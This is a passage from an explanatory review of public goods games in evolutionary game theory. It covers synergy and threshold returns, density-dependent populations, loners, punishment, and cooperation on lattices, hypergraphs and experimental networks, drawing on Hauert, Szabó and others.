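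Hauert and colleagues find that larger groups generally favour defection. With synergy, this effect reverses in very large groups, because w^(N−1) eventually grows faster than N. At r = 3 and w = 1.1, defection always wins in groups of 5, 10 or 20, but in groups of 100 cooperation spreads once 36% cooperate. The hundredth contribution must then be worth about 12,500 times the first, so this result has little bearing on real projects of that size.

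Hauert and McAvoy avoid such explosive growth by letting the interest rate rise or fall in a straight line, from r_1 with one contributor to r_N when all contribute. The turning point is then

x* = (N − r_1) / (2(r_N − r_1)).

In a group of five whose interest rate rises from r_1 = 3 with one contributor to r_N = 4.5 when all contribute, cooperation spreads once more than two thirds of the population cooperate. The interest rate stays below the group size, but the fifth contributor adds a contribution and also raises the return on the other four. A player with four contributing partners therefore earns 3.5 by contributing and 3.3 by holding back.

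A very large population that starts below the turning point cannot cross it by imitation alone, but chance can carry a finite population across. Hauert and McAvoy show that, in large populations where payoffs only weakly influence copying, synergy gives a single cooperator a better chance of taking over than a neutral newcomer would have if x* is below one third.

Some groups may have synergy while others have diminishing returns. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) models such mixed populations. Each group has w = 1 + δ (synergy) with probability p and w = 1 − δ (discounting) otherwise. The two effects do not cancel even when p = 1/2, because synergy adds more to the return on a contribution than discounting removes. With p = 1/2, N = 5, r = 3 and δ = 0.5, the average gain from contributing becomes positive, and cooperation spreads, once about 66% of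 the population cooperates.

### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the N-person stag hunt of Pacheco and colleagues, the pool produces nothing unless at least T players contribute. From T upwards, the payoffs are those of the linear game. They introduce the game with the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia, which hunt in groups of three or four. Two attack from the sides and drive the prey towards one or two others waiting in the centre. The hunt fails with one or two participants, works with three and goes better with four.

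A contribution now has three possible effects. With fewer than T − 1 contributing partners, the player loses c. With exactly T − 1, the contribution brings the whole good into existence, and the player gains T·r·c/N − c. With T or more, the net cost is c(1 − r/N), as usual. The average gain is therefore

(r·c/N)·[T·Pr(j = T − 1) + Pr(j ≥ T)] − c.

The table applies this formula to groups of five.

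| Minimum T | Cooperators can persist if r exceeds | Outcome at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | Defection |
| 3 | 3.3 | Defection |
| 4 | 2.4 | From a start above 64% cooperators, settles at 93% |
| 5 | 1 | From a start above 76% cooperators, all cooperate |

A minimum removes the return when too few people contribute and never makes the project more productive. It can still make cooperation stable, because a player whose contribution is decisive loses more by holding back. With T = 4 and r = 3, such a player gains 1.4 by contributing. At the mixture with 93% cooperators, everyone earns about 1.8 on average, close to the 2 that full cooperation would bring. But universal defection is also stable, and cooperators need a large starting share to escape it.

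Small populations weaken this mechanism. Pacheco and colleagues studied groups of ten with T = 5 and r = 12. In a population of ten, cooperators were always at a disadvantage. In a population of 20, selection favoured them only when they made up roughly half of it. In a population of 40, the result resembled that for an infinite population.

In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough and further contributions add nothing. An alarm call is an example. Suppose the alarm is worth b to each animal and costs the caller c. Calling matters only if no other animal calls, which has probability (1 − x)^(N−1). The gain and cost balance when b(1 − x)^(N−1) = c, so

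x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

If the alarm is worth twice its cost, 50% of animals call when the group is a pair, 16% in groups of five and 0.7% in groups of 100. The chance that nobody calls rises with group size, from 25% to 42% and then to about 50%. Callers never disappear, because an animal gains by calling when everyone else in its group stays silent.

### Is the linear game a special case?

Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, argue that biologists have mistaken the linear game, a special case, for the general problem. They know of no linear public goods outside artificial experiments. Enzymes usually have less effect per molecule as their concentration rises, and cooperative hunting and nesting also have nonlinear benefits. Researchers who start from the linear game conclude that cooperation needs assortment,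 meaning cooperators meet one another more often than by chance. With nonlinear benefits, cooperators and defectors can coexist in randomly formed groups.

Archetti and Scheuring's general model uses an S-shaped benefit curve. If the curve is very steep, almost all of the benefit appears once enough individuals contribute, and if it is very flat, the benefit increases linearly with the number of contributors. Changing the steepness barely changes the mixture of cooperators and defectors unless the curve is almost straight, so they treat the threshold game as a good approximation to many dilemmas and the linear game as a limiting case.

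In a threshold game where a group of 20 needs ten contributors, cooperators can persist if the good is worth more than about 5.5 times the cost of contributing to it. If returns were linear, the good each member receives when everyone contributes would have to be worth more than 20 times the cost. Defection still wins in the threshold game if the good is worth only about three times the cost, and even when cooperators and defectors can coexist, a population with too few cooperators will not reach that mixture.

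Experiments on yeast support their case reasonably well. Greig and Travisano reported in 2004 that cheating benefited yeast cells only when a substantial fraction of the population produced the shared enzyme, which Hauert and colleagues interpret as a sign of coexistence. MacLean and colleagues later found that yeast groups did best with some non-producers present. Archetti and Scheuring note that this result conflicts with the two-player snowdrift game but fits a group game in which additional producers eventually add less benefit than they give up by producing.

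Another of Archetti and Scheuring's examples is less convincing. Some *Salmonella* cells die in releasing a toxin that helps the others, and Ackermann and colleagues explained the persistence of this behaviour by assortment. Archetti and Scheuring reply that the toxin has diminishing returns, which allow coexistence without assortment. In their model, though, producers share in the benefit. A cell that dies gets nothing back, as in the others-only variant, so selection cannot favour its sacrifice in randomly formed groups, whatever the shape of the benefit to other cells.

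Hauert and McAvoy agree that linear goods are probably the exception in nature, but note that theorists and experimenters have concentrated on them. The linear game is easier to analyse because the gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, calls the case in which defection always wins "the strictest form of a social dilemma". This makes the linear game a useful test of other mechanisms. The basic game produces no lasting cooperation, so if cooperation lasts when loners, fines or a network are added, the addition must be responsible.

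The linear game is the hardest test only in that cooperation fails from every starting point. Discounting makes the loss from contributing even larger. At N = 5, r = 3 and w = 0.5, a player whose partners all contribute loses 0.96 by contributing too, compared with 0.4 in the linear game.

Universal defection does not depend on exactly linear returns either. In Hauert and colleagues' model, cooperation at r/N = 0.6 can become stable only if the last contribution is worth at least 1.67 times the first. Weaker synergy still leads to defection, as does any amount of discounting. The linear prediction is therefore reliable when returns are roughly constant, but it can be badly wrong for goods that have strong synergy or need a minimum number of contributors. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds the same two boundaries in well-mixed populations and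 extends the model to hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two players.

### When earnings change the size of the population

The replicator equation tracks only the shares of different strategies, so a population of defectors earning nothing is treated as being as large as a population of cooperators earning (r − 1)c each. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* points out that this is odd in biology, where higher payoffs usually mean more offspring and so a denser population. In 2006, Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli removed the assumption of constant population size by letting births depend on payoffs.

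Imagine a habitat with a fixed number of places. Cooperators occupy a share x of them, defectors a share y, and the remaining share z is empty. Individuals die at a constant rate d and can reproduce only when there is space. With c = 1, Gokhale and Hauert (2016), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas*, write the linear version as

dx/dt = x(z·P_C − d)

dy/dt = y(z·P_D − d).

To form a group, the model draws N places at random, and whoever lives there plays. Empty places therefore reduce group size exactly as loners do, and the defectors' lead is the same F(z) as in the voluntary game, with z now standing for empty space. If f is the share of cooperators among the living, then

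df/dt = −z·f(1 − f)·F(z)

dz/dt = −(1 − z)·[z·f(r − 1)(1 − z^(N−1)) − d].

Suppose the habitat is crowded and most individuals cooperate. Groups are large, so defectors spread and average payoffs fall. Births no longer replace deaths, so the population shrinks and groups get smaller. Once the average group size falls below roughly r, contributors get back more than they put in. The share of cooperators then rises, payoffs recover and the population grows again.

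As in the voluntary game, this can work only if r > 2. The population must also produce enough offspring to replace its dead. Gokhale and Hauert examined groups of up to eight with d = 0.5. Below r = 2.2, no mixture of cooperators and defectors could keep the population in balance, and it died out. From 2.2 to 2.8, a balance existed but was unstable. Between 2.8 and 7.35, the two types could coexist stably, and above 7.35 cooperators took over from most starting points. Solving the two equations gives the following mixtures.

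| r | Places occupied | Cooperators among the living | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 39% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 33% | 1.32 |
| 7 | 88% | 67% | 4.00 |

The last column differs from the voluntary game, where everyone earns σ in the long run no matter how productive the project is. Here the average payoff must equal d/z for births to balance deaths. A more productive project fills more of the habitat, so individuals must earn more to reproduce in the space that is left.

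Empty space is also a riskier way to sustain cooperation than loners. In the voluntary game, a population of defectors gives way to loners, who earn σ and can start cooperating again. In the density model, a population of defectors dies out, and cooperators can die out too if they become so sparse that they rarely find partners (the Allee effect). Coexistence therefore depends on the starting density and mix of strategies as well as on r. As with loners, it also depends on contributors getting part of their own contribution back.

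In 2010, Parvinen let contributions evolve to any level between nothing and the full amount. With an S-shaped benefit, the population evolved into a lasting mixture of individuals who contributed a great deal and others who contributed very little. According to Archetti and Scheuring, this work showed that small changes to the linear density model can alter its outcome.

Gokhale and Hauert combine changing density with synergy and discounting. Synergy lowers the interest rate needed for stable coexistence, and discounting raises it. In one of their examples with synergy, the mixture is already stable at r = 2.35, compared with 2.8 in the linear game, but it disappears near r = 3.1. *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025) models an infinitely large population in which the chance that a group faces diminishing returns rather than synergy changes with the population's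 composition.

The speed of external changes in the interest rate r also matters. When Gokhale and Hauert varied r between 1.5 and 7.5 in the linear game, fast swings had almost the same effect as a constant r of 4.5, and cooperators and defectors coexisted. The population died out when the swings were slow, even though the average r was the same.

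## What changes when players interact only with neighbours?

In a well-mixed population, cooperators die out in the compulsory game whenever the interest rate r is below the group size N. They can survive at lower interest rates if players stay in one place, play with their neighbours and copy only them. The lowest interest rate at which cooperators survive depends on the group size, the copying rule and the number of games each player joins. In simulations of groups of five, it ranges from 2.4 to about 4.6.

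### Hauert and Szabó's lattices

Hauert and Szabó put one player on each site of a lattice, a regular grid that wraps around at the edges. On a square lattice, a player and the four nearest neighbours form a group of five (the von Neumann neighbourhood). Adding the four diagonal neighbours makes a group of nine (the Moore neighbourhood). On their honeycomb lattice, each hexagonal cell touches six others, so groups have seven players.

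At each step, a randomly chosen player compares scores with the neighbours and may switch to a strategy that did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. This is the lattice version of the imitation rule behind the replicator equation. The player then plays one game with all the neighbours, and everyone in the game updates their score, which is their average payoff since they last changed strategy.

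Most simulations had 40,000 players. Hauert and Szabó made 80% of them cooperators at the start so that cooperators would not die out by chance before forming clusters. They let the population settle for 5,000 rounds of 40,000 interactions each, then averaged the results over another 5,000 rounds. Near the thresholds, they ran several simulations with 90,000 players and 10,000 rounds of settling.

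| Group size N | Cooperators survive above r | As a share of N | Defectors die out above r | As a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 0.39 | 3.75 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 0.36 | 4.725 | 0.53 |

Between the two thresholds, cooperators and defectors coexist, which never happens in the linear well-mixed game except at r = N exactly.

Cooperators survive because players copy their neighbours, which creates clusters of players with the same strategy. Cooperators then have more cooperating partners than defectors do, whereas in randomly formed groups both have the same number on average.

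Suppose a straight border separates cooperators from defectors, the groups have five players, and only the game centred on each player counts. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4r/5 − 1, while the defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns r/5. The cooperator therefore earns more whenever r is above 5/3. At r = 2.4, for example, the cooperator earns 0.92 and the defector 0.48.

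Clusters are weaker at their corners, where a cooperator has only two cooperating neighbours and needs r above 2.5 to earn more than an adjacent defector. A lone defector inside a cluster earns 4r/5, which is 1 more than each cooperator next to it, whatever the interest rate. Clusters can therefore grow in some places while defectors invade them in others.

Where cooperators survive, they earn more on average than defectors. Defectors can still persist because players copy only their neighbours, and the cooperators with the highest incomes are deep inside clusters, where they have no defecting neighbours to copy them.

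Hauert and Szabó conclude that cooperation is harder to establish in larger groups, because the threshold for r rises from 2.4 in groups of five to 3.265 in groups of nine. That is true for a given r, but the threshold falls as a share of the group size N. Contributors in groups of five must get back at least 48 cents of each dollar they pay in, while 36 cents is enough in groups of nine. Clustering can therefore make up for a larger net cost of contributing in the larger groups.

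The shape of the neighbourhood changes along with group size (N), so group size alone may not explain the results. Hauert and Szabó also simulated games between pairs, in which each player picks one neighbour at random. Cooperators survived above r ≈ 1.675 with six possible partners and above r ≈ 1.735 with eight, although N was 2 in both cases. The threshold was higher with eight because more potential partners expose a cluster of cooperators to more defectors.

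### Loners on a lattice

In the voluntary version, with σ = 0.8, loners lowered the interest rate at which cooperators could survive.

| Group size N | Threshold without loners | Threshold with loners | Reduction | Loners die out above r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 1.235 | 3.7 |

Hauert and Szabó's thresholds imply that the reduction due to loners grows steadily with group size and is largest for groups of nine. However, they print 1.35 instead of 0.95 for groups of seven, and they conclude that the honeycomb lattice gains most from loners. The printed figure equals 3.15 − 1.8, the width of the range of r in which all three strategies coexist, so it looks like a subtraction from the wrong column.

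The threshold of 1.8 is also the lowest possible at this σ, because loners earn more than players in a fully cooperative group when r is below 1 + σ. The thresholds for groups of five and seven are already at this limit, so a lower σ might have produced a larger reduction.

As in a well-mixed population, loners make groups smaller, which raises the return on a contribution. On a lattice, they also occupy sites that defectors would otherwise hold along the edges of clusters. Cooperators expand into areas held by loners, defectors advance into the cooperators' clusters, and loners replace the defectors, producing waves that travel across the lattice. Above the interest rates in the last column, cooperators no longer need this protection. Loners disappear, and everyone participates even though they could opt out.

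When all three strategies coexist in groups of five or more, average income stays close to σ, much as it does in the Red Queen result for well-mixed populations. For pairs on the square lattice, the three strategies coexist between r = 1.8 and about 1.87, but average income is below σ, so the players would earn more if they all stayed out. Income recovers quickly once r is high enough for loners to disappear. Pairs on the honeycomb lattice avoid this loss because the population goes directly from all loners to all cooperators at r = 1.8.

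### Phase transitions

In a 2002 companion article, Szabó and Hauert examined how strategies disappear at these thresholds. They set σ = 1 and used groups of five on square lattices with up to four million players. They also used the curved imitation rule, under which a player sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less.

In the compulsory game, cooperators survived only above a threshold of r = 4.526. Just above it, they lived in small, isolated colonies that wandered across the lattice, merged and split. As r fell toward the threshold, their share of the population shrank roughly in proportion to (r − 4.526)^0.55. This phase transition belongs to a class called directed percolation, which describes many processes that can either spread or die out.

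With loners, all three strategies coexisted from r = 2 to r = 4.6005. Loners made cooperation possible at less than half the interest rate cooperators needed without them. At the upper limit, loners died out through the same kind of transition, even though the population around them was a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors instead of uniform.

By contrast, as r fell towards its lower limit of 2, defectors became rare, and cooperators and loners became equally common and formed ever larger patches. These patches grew much like those in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, near its critical temperature.

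Small simulations are unreliable near r = 2 because the few remaining defectors can die out by chance. Cooperators then take over, and the simulation shows full cooperation where a larger lattice would keep all three strategies. Szabó and Hauert needed very large lattices and carefully prepared starting patterns to avoid this.

They also tried to calculate the compulsory threshold with pair approximation, a method that tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs on neighbouring sites. The method gave 2.694 instead of 4.526. Survival evidently depends on larger patterns, such as cluster shape, that pairs of neighbours do not capture.

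### What makes a comparison fair

The next table compares models in which every player has four neighbours and every group has five members. In a well-mixed population, the threshold for all of them would be 5.

| Model | Games that count towards a player's score | Copying rule | Cooperators survive above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and Szabó | Average since the last change of strategy | Proportional to the lead | 2.4 |
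| Szabó and Hauert | One game | Curved, little noise | 4.526 |
| Helbing and colleagues | Sum of five games | Curved, moderate noise | 3.74 |

The last row of the table comes from *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010). The lowest and highest thresholds differ by about 2.1, more than twice the effect of raising the group size from five to nine on Hauert and Szabó's lattices (about 0.9). The rows differ in more than one respect, so they do not show how much each feature contributes. However, Hauert notes that clustering generally helps cooperators and random noise favours defectors. This fits the low threshold for players who average their payoffs and never copy anyone who earns less.

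A lattice can also help defectors survive. In Helbing and colleagues' model, cooperators on a lattice eliminate defectors only when r is above 5.49, whereas in a randomly mixed population they would do so just above 5. Between those values, there is less cooperation on the lattice than there would be with random mixing.

Comparisons across group sizes should use r/N as well as r. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, simulated groups of four to nine on several lattices. Players with more neighbours needed a higher r to sustain cooperation. When Flores and colleagues plotted the same results against r/N, the order reversed on the two-dimensional lattices, and more neighbours meant more cooperation. Three- and four-dimensional lattices did not follow this pattern. (Names can mislead as well. Flores and colleagues' "honeycomb" has three neighbours per player,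 and Hauert and Szabó's honeycomb corresponds to their triangular lattice.)

The number of games each player joins also affects cooperation. In many lattice models, a player joins the game centred on their own site and one centred on each neighbour. With four neighbours, a player belongs to five overlapping groups, and their payoff depends on players up to two steps away. Flores and colleagues generally found more cooperation at the same r/N when payoffs came from all these games than when they came only from the game centred on the player's own site.

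Overlapping groups can change which lattice supports more cooperation. The square lattice and the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, both give each player four neighbours, but on the kagome lattice linked players also share a neighbour. Cooperation was higher on the kagome lattice when only the player's own game counted, and higher on the square lattice when the four neighbours' games counted too. The square lattice's advantage depended on starting with 50% cooperators. Starting from 10%, cooperators died out on the square lattice but could survive on the kagome lattice, where smaller clusters could persist.

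Summing payoffs over several games also increases the payoff differences between players, so the same amount of noise has less influence on whom they copy. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, therefore scaled both r and the noise by group size. For pairs on a square lattice, cooperators needed the lowest r at an intermediate level of noise, and the threshold returned to r = N when noise was very low or very high. In groups of five, cooperators did best with almost no noise. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to shared groups, which connect players who are not neighbours.

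Even in a well-mixed population, the threshold for cooperation depends on who compares payoffs and which games count. When Flores and colleagues drew each player's group at random from the whole population at every step, cooperation survived only above r = N, as expected. They then required any two players who compared payoffs to belong to each other's groups. When payoffs came from a single game, cooperators died out even at r > N, because the defector in each comparison always benefited from the cooperator's contribution. When payoffs came from all overlapping games, cooperators could survive, but only above a threshold higher than N.

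### Very large neighbourhoods

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) studied groups of 5 to 445 players on a lattice. When players' payoffs included all their overlapping groups, the r/N that cooperators needed fell as groups grew and showed no sign of returning to 1, the threshold in a well-mixed population.

It fell most when players copied only their nearest neighbours, and less when they could copy anyone who shared a group with them. Cooperators benefit when players earn part of their income in groups that do not include the people who might copy them. When players counted their income from only one game but could copy anyone in any of their groups, cooperation was easiest at an intermediate group size.

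Competition between cooperators and defectors also unfolds differently in large groups. In one example with 445 players per group and r/N = 0.6, clusters of cooperators spread rapidly at first. But as defectors became rare, the few that remained shared in pools that almost everyone else had contributed to. Their payoffs rose, and they eventually took over the whole population. In groups of five at r/N = 0.7, cooperators declined from the start.

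Szolnoki and Perc say that their results support the experiments by Isaac and colleagues, in which groups of 40 and 100 students contributed more than smaller groups at a low marginal return. The effect of group size has the same direction in both, but the students played in separate groups with no lattice connecting them, so clustering cannot explain their contributions.

### When structure leaves the threshold unchanged

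Researchers can calculate thresholds exactly in some models if payoffs only slightly influence copying, a condition called weak selection. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) covers networks in which everyone has k neighbours and no two linked players have a neighbour in common. Each player joins k + 1 overlapping games of k + 1 players. If players update by comparing themselves with one neighbour, cooperation spreads only when r > k + 1. The network does not change the threshold, because k + 1 is the group size.

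Clustering does not help cooperators here because each player competes with immediate neighbours, who also benefit from the player's contributions. This result holds only under weak selection, where payoffs have little influence on players' choices. Szabó and Hauert's players also compare themselves with one neighbour, but payoffs strongly influence their choices, and they cooperate at interest rates below 5.

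The update rule can change the answer even under weak selection. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* uses a death-birth rule, in which a random player gives up their strategy and copies someone from their groups, with higher earners more likely to serve as models. Its networks are hypergraphs, which define each group directly instead of deriving it from links between pairs. If every player belongs to k groups of N members, where N is 2 or 3, selection favours cooperation when

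r > N·k/(k + 1).

Interacting only with neighbours helps cooperators because neighbouring players tend to be similar. Under weak selection, counting all but one of a player's k groups, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating partner than a defector. That partner adds r/N to its income (with c = 1). The cooperator also gets back r/N from each of its own k contributions, which cost k in total. Cooperators therefore do better when (k + 1)r/N > k. If each player belongs to two groups of three, the threshold for r is 2 instead of 3. With ten groups of three, it is about 2.7, so the benefit of structure shrinks as players join more groups.

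Structure makes a bigger difference in the others-only game, where cooperators lose at every interest rate in a well-mixed population. On the hypergraph, cooperation can spread when r > k(N − 1), which means r > 4 when each player belongs to two groups of three. The return from the extra cooperating partner has to cover the whole cost of contributing.

### Networks with hubs

In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues combine two-player games with three-player games. In a well-mixed population, the combination can produce an outcome that neither game produces alone if one game has synergy and the other has diminishing returns.

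Suppose that three quarters of games have two players, and the second contribution is worth half as much as the first. The other games have three players, and each contribution is worth 1.8 times the one before. At r = 2.22, the equations give two stable outcomes. A population that starts with fewer than about 84% cooperators settles at 18% cooperators, and one that starts with more reaches full cooperation.

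Llabrés and colleagues then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, using a synergy of 1.5 in the three-player games. With these values, cooperators in a well-mixed population can survive above r ≈ 2.18 and take over above r ≈ 2.67. Hypergraphs in which everyone belonged to the same number of groups gave nearly the same results. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to their update rule, which compares pairs of players, and warn against treating such networks as equivalent to well-mixed populations in general.

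In scale-free hypergraphs, a few players, called hubs, belong to far more groups than the rest. Cooperation appeared at lower interest rates in these hypergraphs, and some values of r allowed several long-run outcomes. Players add up their payoffs from all their games, and hubs play more games, so a hub surrounded by cooperators can earn far more than others and spread its strategy widely.

A network with hubs can help or hinder cooperation at the same interest rate r, depending on which strategy the hubs start with. In simulations where the 5% of players who started as cooperators were hubs, full cooperation appeared at a much lower r than when they were the least connected players. When the least connected players started as cooperators, full cooperation required a higher r than in a well-mixed population.

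### Punishment among neighbours

In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher can't reach most defectors, but on a network it fines the same neighbours it competes with. Wang and colleagues calculate when this helps, using groups of five with r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.7, where γ is the cost of each fine. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows the share of punishers needed to overcome defectors when there are no second-order free riders.

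| Fine β | Well-mixed | On the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | Defectors always win |
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 14% | Punishers always win |

Interacting only with neighbours hinders punishers when the fine is below 0.9 and helps them when it is higher. This threshold is γ + 2(1 − r/N)/k, where γ is the cost to the punisher and k is the number of neighbours, so the fine must be somewhat larger than the cost of imposing it before punishing neighbours is worthwhile.

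When players interact only with their neighbours on a network, defectors die out from any starting mixture of cooperators, defectors and punishers if the fine is above about 4.63. In a well-mixed population, a large enough majority of defectors survives however high the fine is. Once defectors have disappeared from the network, the shares of cooperators and punishers change only by chance.

Pool punishment can instead produce a cycle. Wang and colleagues assume that a single punisher among a defector's co-players triggers the full fine. With a fee of 0.7 and a fine above 2.75, pool punishers displace defectors, cooperators who do not pay the fee displace the punishers, and defectors displace those cooperators. This cycle prevents permanent defection even without loners, whereas defectors take over in the well-mixed version of the game.

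These results assume weak selection, but earlier simulations with stronger selection show similar patterns. Helbing and colleagues describe how punishers on a lattice can eliminate second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish. At first, defectors spread almost everywhere, leaving only small islands of contributors. Inside an island there is nobody to punish, so both types of contributor earn the same, and chance soon leaves each island with only one type. Islands of punishers can then survive next to defectors and expand, while islands of non-punishers lose to them.

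In groups of five at r = 3.8, where punishing four defectors cost 0.1, defectors disappeared once the fine for having four punishing co-players reached about 0.33 per game. That is not much more than the 0.24 per game that defecting saves at this interest rate. Second-order free riders died out at a lower fine.

Helbing and colleagues also studied defectors who punish other defectors. These punishers raised cooperation only when fines were moderate and punishing reduced their own payoff very little. When fines were high, they punished one another so heavily that they disappeared, and the population behaved as if there were no punishment.

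### Groups that change

The models so far keep each player's neighbourhood fixed. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, Miszczak (2025) lets some players, called roaming agents, choose a new set of partners from time to time. When they could choose up to a maximum number of partners from the whole population, a moderate share of roaming agents (roughly 10% to 50%) lowered the r needed for cooperation, but a larger share raised it again.

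The benefit was less consistent when players could choose only from nearby sites. It appeared when all players updated simultaneously, but was weaker when they updated one at a time, and almost vanished for Moore neighbourhoods. So part of the effect may come from the timing of updates.

*Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) models groups whose members stay the same but whose interest rate r can change. A group moves to the higher of two interest rates with a probability equal to its share of cooperators raised to the power α, which measures how sensitive the group's environment is to defection. If four of five members cooperate, the probability is 80% at α = 1 but only 41% at α = 4. Cooperation did not change in proportion to α. Comparing such a model with the basic game by using a single average r would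 be misleading, because groups of cooperators have a higher r than groups of defectors.

*Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026) models a network that changes in response to payoffs. The interest rate is the same for every group, so a group that loses members offers a higher marginal return, much as groups do when loners stay out.

### Experiments on networks

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) tested whether network structure affects how much people contribute. In each game, 24 people played with their neighbours on one of five networks, ranging from separate, fully connected groups to a random network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. They expected conditional cooperators to encourage one another most in tightly connected groups.

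Suri and Watts found that average contributions did not differ significantly between the networks. A player's generosity affected direct neighbours, but the effect did not spread to those neighbours' own neighbours. They conclude either that people are not conditional cooperators or that connected neighbours do not reinforce each other's cooperation.

The result does not fit a simple imitation model either. In a separate group where everyone plays together, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so contributions should have been lowest in these groups if people copied their highest-earning neighbours. Human players may not follow the copying rules that produce clusters on a lattice, in which case the thresholds from simulations are of little use for predicting their behaviour.

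*Statistical physics of human cooperation* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to pay to help all their neighbours. Cooperation declined in a fixed network and in a well-mixed group. It remained stable in a network where 30% of pairs could change their connection in each round, because people preferred to connect with cooperators. Players on Hauert and Szabó's lattices cannot choose their neighbours, so their clusters form only through copying.
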